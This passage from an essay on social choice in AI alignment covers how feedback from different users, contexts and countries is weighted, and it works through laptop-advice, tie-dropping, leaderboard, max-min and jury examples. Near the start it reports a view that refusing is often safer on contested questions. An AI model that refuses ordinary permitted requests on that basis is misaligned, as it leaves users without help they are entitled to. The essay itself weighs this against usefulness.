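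Halpern and colleagues accept that a calibrated ensemble may be the wrong tool for highly contested or sensitive questions, where they think a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, is often safer. They also warn that frequent refusals make a system less useful and that an apparently neutral answer can contain a biased framing. For the question about meat, one answer that explains the main views seems better than a random verdict, because a user who gets a verdict can't tell that somebody else got the opposite one.

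Lotteries can also be unfair between users. Two tenants who ask whether they can withhold rent should get the same legal advice, but a lottery might give them different answers. Having had an equal chance of the better answer does little to help the tenant who got the worse one. The developer could make the advice consistent by drawing once and giving everyone the result, but if majority preferences form a cycle, a majority would prefer some other answer whichever one was drawn.

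The objection is stronger against some methods than others. A maximal lottery randomises only when there is no Condorcet winner, which is rare in most of the human voting data, though it may be more common among large sets of similar responses. Proportional policies and random draws from an ensemble vary their answers whenever people disagree, so choosing which questions to use them for requires much more care. They suit requests such as names for a cat or openings for a story, where variety is welcome and a user who dislikes an answer loses only the time it takes to ask again.

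## Whose preferences count: choosing the contexts and their weights

Every method that averages over contexts depends on how much each context counts, whether it produces a single winner, a lottery or a policy like that of Kim and colleagues, which gives each answer roughly in proportion to its support. A developer can choose the weights deliberately, but more often they result from who happened to give feedback, and the system then serves those people best.

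### Five ways to weight the same people

Suppose 100 people ask an AI system how to free up space on a laptop. Response a is a single command that deletes old files, response b explains how to decide which files to delete, and response c says to make a backup first. Ten of the people are technicians, who each ask 30 times a month. The other 90 are home users, who each ask twice a month, and 30 of them have no backup.

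| Context | People | Conversations | a beats b | a beats c | b beats c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technician | 10 | 300 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Home user with a backup | 60 | 120 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Home user without a backup | 30 | 60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Technicians prefer a, home users with a backup prefer b, and home users without one prefer c. The marginal winner depends on the weights:

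| Weighting | Technicians | With a backup | Without a backup | Winner | Its narrowest win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By conversation | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% | a | 0.67 against b |
| By person | 10% | 60% | 30% | b | 0.59 against c |
| By group, technicians and home users equally | 50% | 33.3% | 16.7% | a | 0.58 against b |
| By context, equally | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | b | 0.55 against a |
| By what is at stake | 2.7% | 16.2% | 81.1% | c | 0.77 against b |

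The last row assumes that a person without a backup has ten times as much at stake as anyone else.

A company that trains on all the feedback in its logs is roughly weighting by conversation. One reason to do this is that each conversation is an occasion when somebody needs help. But each technician then counts 15 times as much as each home user. The contest between a and b has a threshold, like the earlier one at 0.6, and a wins once technicians have more than 40% of the weight. Technicians are a tenth of the people but have well over half of the conversations, so a wins under this weighting and would lose if each person counted equally.

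Weighting by person removes this advantage. Aiyer and Shao weight by person when they define average utility, averaging first over each user's tasks and then over users. The obvious objection is that someone who relies on the system all day has no more say than someone who tried it twice.

Equal weights for groups can protect a small group that would otherwise lose every contest. Here they protect the heavy users, the technicians, each of whom counts nine times as much as a home user. The developer also has to choose the groups, and dividing the same people by age or language would produce different weights.

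Equal weights for contexts are even easier to change by accident. If the developer splits the technicians into those who work at a help desk and those who visit offices, their share rises from a third to a half. The winner then changes from b to a, although nobody's preferences have changed. (Giving each context one vote has the same weakness.)

For this question, weighting by stakes seems best. A technician who gets *c* loses a few seconds reading about backups, while somebody who gets *a* may lose their family photos. A rough comparison is enough, as it was with the Pell Grants, because *c* wins whenever the people without backups have more than 1.75 times as much at stake as the others. When the stakes look more alike, the earlier objections to comparing benefits between people apply.

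A developer doesn't have to accept the weights in the data. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) separates three quantities: how often each person's comparisons appear in training, how often each question comes up in use, and how much each person's welfare counts. Its model assumes that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the same features of a response, measured in a common unit. The policy with the highest total welfare then follows the weighted average of people's preferences, with weights that the developer states openly. The laptop company could use its 300 technician conversations to learn exactly what technicians want, and still give technicians 10% of the weight.

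### Weights that nobody chose

Many comparison tools let people declare a tie, and analysts often drop the ties before averaging. This can change the weights for some pairs of responses but not for others.

Suppose people in context 1 rank three responses in the order a, b, c, and people in context 2 rank them c, a, b. The contexts have weights 0.6 and 0.4. If nobody declares a tie, the higher-ranked response always wins, so a beats b every time and beats c with probability 0.6. This makes a the Condorcet winner.

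Now suppose people in context 1 declare a tie in half their comparisons between a and c. Dropping those ties halves the influence of context 1 on this pair, from 0.6 to 0.3, while context 2 keeps its 0.4. Response c then beats a with probability 0.4/0.7, or 0.571. Since a still beats b, and b still beats c with probability 0.6, the three responses form a cycle that the declared weights don't produce.

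Alqithami gives the general formula. Let r_ab(c) be the share of comparisons between a and b in context c that have a winner. After the analyst drops the ties, the weight of context c for that pair is

q_c r_ab(c) / Σ_d q_d r_ab(d),

where the sum runs over all contexts d. The weights stay the same only if ties are equally common in every context for that pair. In the example, the cycle appears when fewer than two-thirds of the comparisons between a and c in context 1 have a winner.

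The remedy is to calculate the win probabilities within each context first and then apply the declared weights. This requires a context label on every comparison and at least some decisive comparisons for each pair in each context. Counting each tie as half a win for each side is simpler, but c still beats a, with probability 0.55. This result may be right. If people in context 1 declared ties because they didn't care, their support for a over c is weaker. If they declared ties because the two responses were hard to compare, it is less clear that their context should lose influence.

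Weights can also differ between pairs because people compared the pairs on different tasks. If people compared a with b mostly on coding questions and b with c mostly on poems, no single set of weights describes the data.

How much harm can wrong weights do? The limit described earlier assumed that the win probabilities within each context were exactly right. Alqithami's full version allows for errors in both. If hats mark the developer's estimates and ε_c is the largest error in any win probability in context c, then

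|P̂_ab − P_ab| ≤ Σ_c q̂_c ε_c + ½ Σ_c |q̂_c − q_c|.

The first term covers errors within contexts, and the second covers errors in the weights, which change the average by Σ_c (q̂_c − q_c) P_ab(c). Both sets of weights sum to one, so subtracting 1/2 from every P_ab(c) leaves this sum unchanged. The shifted values lie between −1/2 and 1/2, which gives the factor of ½.

If every context's probabilities are within 0.03 of the truth and the errors in the weights add up to 0.08, the limit is 0.07. Any response whose true win probability is above 0.57 still wins in the developer's estimate. In the tie example, the weights for a and c move from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.429 and 0.571, so the limit is 0.171, and a's win probability falls by exactly that much. In the laptop example, switching from weights by person to weights by conversation gives a limit of 0.525, which is too large to guarantee any result.

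Correct weights don't help if models never produce the responses that people want. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between responses that expressed different values, such as secular or traditional ones, and their preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same everyday prompts to 21 language models. In English, the models' responses almost always leaned towards secular values and self-expression, which covered only 41% of people's preferences.

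Annotators usually choose among at most four responses. When one model wrote all four independently, the set included a response with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking a model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. Models fine-tuned towards a particular value beat the originals about half the time when trained on ordinary responses, and about 70% to 90% of the time when trained on the more varied ones. GPT-4o both chose the preferred responses and judged the results, so this test shows what models can learn from each kind of data, not how satisfied people would be.

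### Who gives the feedback

Zhang and colleagues also collected the Community Alignment dataset, which they compare with two earlier datasets. The per-person averages in this table are calculated from their totals.

| Dataset | Annotators | Comparisons | Average per annotator | Not in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 115 | 169,352 | 1,473 | 0% |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 18 | 1% |
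| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 65 | 66% |

A reward model trained on the first dataset reflects the judgments of 115 people. The later datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, are much broader, but neither represents the world's population. PRISM's participants are English-speaking online workers who tend to be white, Western and educated. Community Alignment covers five countries, with subsets that balance age, gender and ethnicity.

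The amount of data from each country also acts as a weight. *PLURAL* (2026), a newer dataset of values from several countries, uses the conversations in Community Alignment that annotators started themselves, which provide 53,988 rows for India and 32,648 for Brazil. Pooling the rows would give India about 1.7 times Brazil's weight, although India has nearly seven times as many people. Weighting the two countries equally would require a different correction from weighting their inhabitants equally.

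Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, tested how the choice of annotators affects everyone else. They drew groups of PRISM participants at random, used each group's average ratings to choose one of 21 language models, and measured how well it suited the wider population. Groups of ten made worse choices than groups of 100. Groups drawn only from men, from white people or from people aged 45 and over tended to choose models that suited people outside those demographics less well.

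In the US data, a panel of 100 white participants tended to choose a better model for the population as a whole than a representative panel of 100 did, but a worse one for people who weren't white. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would prefer the all-white panel and miss that second effect.

No model satisfied everyone. When Americans saw the most popular model alongside three others chosen at random, they preferred it 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. A model with that record may still beat every rival head to head, so this result doesn't rule out a marginal winner.

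Ali, Zhao and colleagues (*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, 2026) went further and trained models on feedback from different groups. Each of their 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, giving 27,375 ratings. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. On emotional awareness, Black participants rated them 44% higher than white participants did, and conservatives rated them about 27% higher than liberals did.

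The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models on feedback from contrasting groups, using equal amounts from each group. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by about 3.5 percentage points. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by about 5 points, and training on white instead of Black participants' ratings raised it by a similar amount. These effects are modest. Fine-tuning on everybody's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by about 24 points, roughly seven times the difference between training on women's and men's ratings.

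People within each group also disagreed a lot. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. Giving women the right weight therefore doesn't settle which women's judgments the model follows. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models, so "less toxic" reflects one AI model's standard, although it agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

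How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more than whose feedback they used:

| Treatment of several ratings of one response | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Keep the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Keep one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating gives the model more data, which could explain part of why this outperforms majority voting. But averaging does nearly as well with only one rating per response. A minority that finds a response very toxic still affects the average, even when it can't change the majority vote, so averaging protects minorities better in this respect. However, the study covers only two countries and one subject.

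### A large group with no model on the list

A group can have a large weight and still have none of its preferred options ranked near the top. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 60% of users rank six AI models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. A Bradley-Terry leaderboard puts a, b and c at the top, and these are the three models the smaller group likes least.

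The researchers then describe a second population, with ten equally common rankings, in which every head-to-head result is the same as in the first. In this population, the same top three (a, b and c) includes everyone's favourite. A leaderboard that pools single comparisons is the same for both populations.

Haghtalab and colleagues detect the difference with a standard called local stability. A list of k models is locally stable if, for every model left off it, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to everything on the list. In the first population, 40% of users prefer f to a, b and c. The limit for a list of three is a third, so the list isn't locally stable.

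They tested leaderboards on a simulation built from LMArena votes, with 20 AI models and 20 types of user, one for each of the largest prompt categories. Each type's rankings clustered around the Bradley-Terry ranking for its category. When users of the same type mostly agreed, the ordinary leaderboard's top four and top five both failed, because more than a quarter of users preferred some excluded model to all of the top four, and more than a fifth preferred one to all of the top five. With more disagreement within each type, only the top five failed, and with a great deal of disagreement, none failed.

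Haghtalab and colleagues propose a method that builds the list in stages, each time looking for models that suit users dissatisfied with the earlier choices. Its lists were locally stable in every version of this simulation. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker. It allows slightly more than 16/k of users to prefer an excluded model, where k is the length of the list, so it provides no assurance for lists of 16 or fewer. The method also needs to ask each user several questions, roughly in proportion to the length of the list. The simulation may overstate how many people a leaderboard fails, because it treats each user as interested in one category of prompt, while real users ask for things as different as code and recipes.

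### Protecting the worst-off group

Another approach judges a policy by how it treats the group it serves worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, argue that a single reward model can't align a system with diverse preferences. Their alternative uses several reward models and trains the policy π to achieve

max over π, min over groups g of R_g(π),

where R_g(π) is the average reward that group g's model gives the policy. As *MPO* (2025) explains, this generalises training on a weighted sum of rewards. The developer chooses the policy, and an imaginary opponent then chooses the weights that make it look worst. All the weight goes to whichever group is doing worst.

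In the laptop example, suppose we measure a group's benefit from a response by how often its members prefer it to a random one of the other two. The lowest score for b is 0.425, among technicians. The lowest for a is 0.15, among people without backups, and the lowest for c is 0.125, among technicians. If the developer must give everyone the same response, max-min therefore selects b. If we instead measure benefit by what people could lose, those without backups are worst off under both a and b, and max-min selects c.

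This dependence on the measure is a serious problem for learned rewards. Adding 5 to every score in one group's Bradley-Terry model leaves its predictions unchanged, but could make the worst-off group look like the best-off one. The developer therefore needs a common zero as well as a common unit, and could set the zero by measuring each group's improvement over the original model.

Max-min can also impose large losses on most people for a tiny gain to a few. Suppose one response gives 99% of people a benefit of 0.90 and the rest 0.50, while another gives everyone 0.51. Max-min picks the second, so 99% of people lose 0.39 and 1% gain 0.01. The robust lotteries of Khalaf and colleagues reduce this problem by limiting how far the weights can move. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead maximise total welfare subject to a limit on how much any person or group may lose. Max-min is the special case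 where this limit is as strict as possible. A limit of this kind seems better for most purposes, because it prevents serious harm without giving the worst-off group control over every small choice.

Protecting a group also requires knowing what it wants, and small groups usually supply the least data. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) considers how to divide a limited feedback budget among types of user, given explicit priorities for their welfare. To learn a small group's preferences accurately, a developer might collect far more comparisons from it than its population share would warrant, and then reduce its weight when averaging so that the extra data doesn't give it more influence.

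### Who should choose the weights?

At present, developers usually choose the contexts and their weights, often without noticing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors optimises "an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences". There are good reasons to leave some of the choice with developers. They know how people use the system, they can correct mistakes quickly, and the public knows whom to blame. They can also refuse to serve some preferences. The position paper *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that a non-negotiable minimum standard should come first, even though it rules out "a vast array of actual human preferences".

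A company has a reason to favour heavy users and paying customers, because it earns more from them. A minimum standard gives whoever writes it a lot of power, especially over moral questions, where people disagree about which views to exclude. Ali and colleagues suggest regular audits of which groups dominate the data. These would make it harder for a company to use bad weights unknowingly, though the company would still have to decide which weights to use.

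Users could choose instead. They know what they need, and they bear many of the consequences. But the people who vote on a chatbot's behaviour are likely to be its keenest users, so heavy users would count for more, as they do under weighting by conversation. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues add that users' preferences can conflict with their own interests, as when people want a chatbot to seem human despite evidence that this can harm them. Users' preferences can also conflict with other people's interests, as with the landlord who wants a persuasive letter to a tenant.

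Adding up utilities also gives users a reason to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that two methods remove this incentive in their model. One holds a separate vote on each choice the system will face. The other, random dictatorship, follows the preferences of one person drawn at random. Both work by ignoring how strongly people say they feel, so neither can respond to high stakes, such as the risk of losing every photo.

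A third possibility is to include everyone whom the system affects. The case for this is clearest when the people affected aren't users. Wojtowicz and colleagues apply their method to preferences about who should receive a donated kidney and where a charity should send food. A hospital's staff would use the kidney system, but its patients' survival could depend on the result. Still, it is hard to say where this group ends. A popular chatbot affects nearly everyone a little, including people not yet born, who can't answer surveys. Giving everyone an equal say would leave those most affected, such as the patients, with little influence, while weighting people by how much the system affects them requires measuring that effect.

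The remaining option is a public process, such as a citizens' assembly or a decision by an elected government. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that pooling different people's feedback into one reward model is already a social choice, so developers should use social choice theory to do it well. Halpern and colleagues similarly describe alignment as finding fair principles for including the values people actually hold. A public process also leaves room for discussion, and those who lose may still accept the result as legitimate.

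Social choice theory is more useful for comparing voting rules than for deciding who the voters are. A developer can learn from it that Borda's rule rewards strategic answers, but not whether Brazilians should have a say in a chatbot that an American company trains. A vote can't settle this either, because someone must first decide who may vote. Public processes are also slow, and a majority may choose weights that favor itself.

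A mixture seems more workable than any of these alone. A public body could set the broad rules, such as counting everyone equally and limiting the harm any group may suffer. Developers would then measure how many people are in each context and publish the weights they use. Outsiders could check the weights, though they might still disagree about which contexts to separate.

### When values change

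Any set of weights goes out of date as the population and its values change. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, imagines that researchers in 1956 had built a widely used AI system and aligned it with the values of their time. That system would now seem repressive, and people's constant use of it would have made those values harder to change.

Freedman's proposal replaces the single reward model with a jury. Each juror is a real person's reward model, which combines a small set of shared reward functions using that person's own weights, as in the personalised models described earlier. When somebody asks a question, the language model writes several candidate responses, the jurors rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner. As values change, the developer recruits new people, asks each a few questions, and adds their reward models to the jury without retraining the language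 model.

To demonstrate this, Freedman simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries and had juries of 30 vote on responses to three questions. This table shows which numbered response to a question about gender equality won most often.

| Jury | Plurality | Instant runoff | Copeland | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16th century | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 20th century | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 21st century | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
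| Equal numbers from each | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |

The jury's make-up determines the answer, and the voting rule matters only when the jury is mixed. The 21st-century jurors are a third of the mixed jury, but their favourite doesn't come first under any rule. Freedman set each century's values by hand, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence of what people in the 16th century would have chosen.

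Freedman also proves a limit on how far a jury can drift from the population. Suppose the developer recruits the same number of jurors in each round and keeps those from the last ω rounds, and the population's values move by at most δ per round. A juror recruited j rounds ago is then out of date by at most jδ, and averaging over j from 0 to ω − 1 gives (ω − 1)δ/2. The total distance between the jury and the population is at most this amount plus the errors from estimating each juror's values and from having a limited number of jurors. Keeping jurors for five rounds instead of one makes the jury five times as large, but its members can then be out of date by up to 2δ on average.

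The limit covers only values that the original reward functions can express. If people start to care about something that nobody considered when the developer trained those functions, new jurors can't vote for it. The method also depends on reward models that capture real differences between individuals, and the studies of personalisation found little evidence of such differences in existing data.

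A more basic objection is that values can get worse. The method follows any change in the population's values, and the system's own answers may contribute to that change. A fixed minimum standard would limit the damage, but it would also preserve the views of whoever wrote it.
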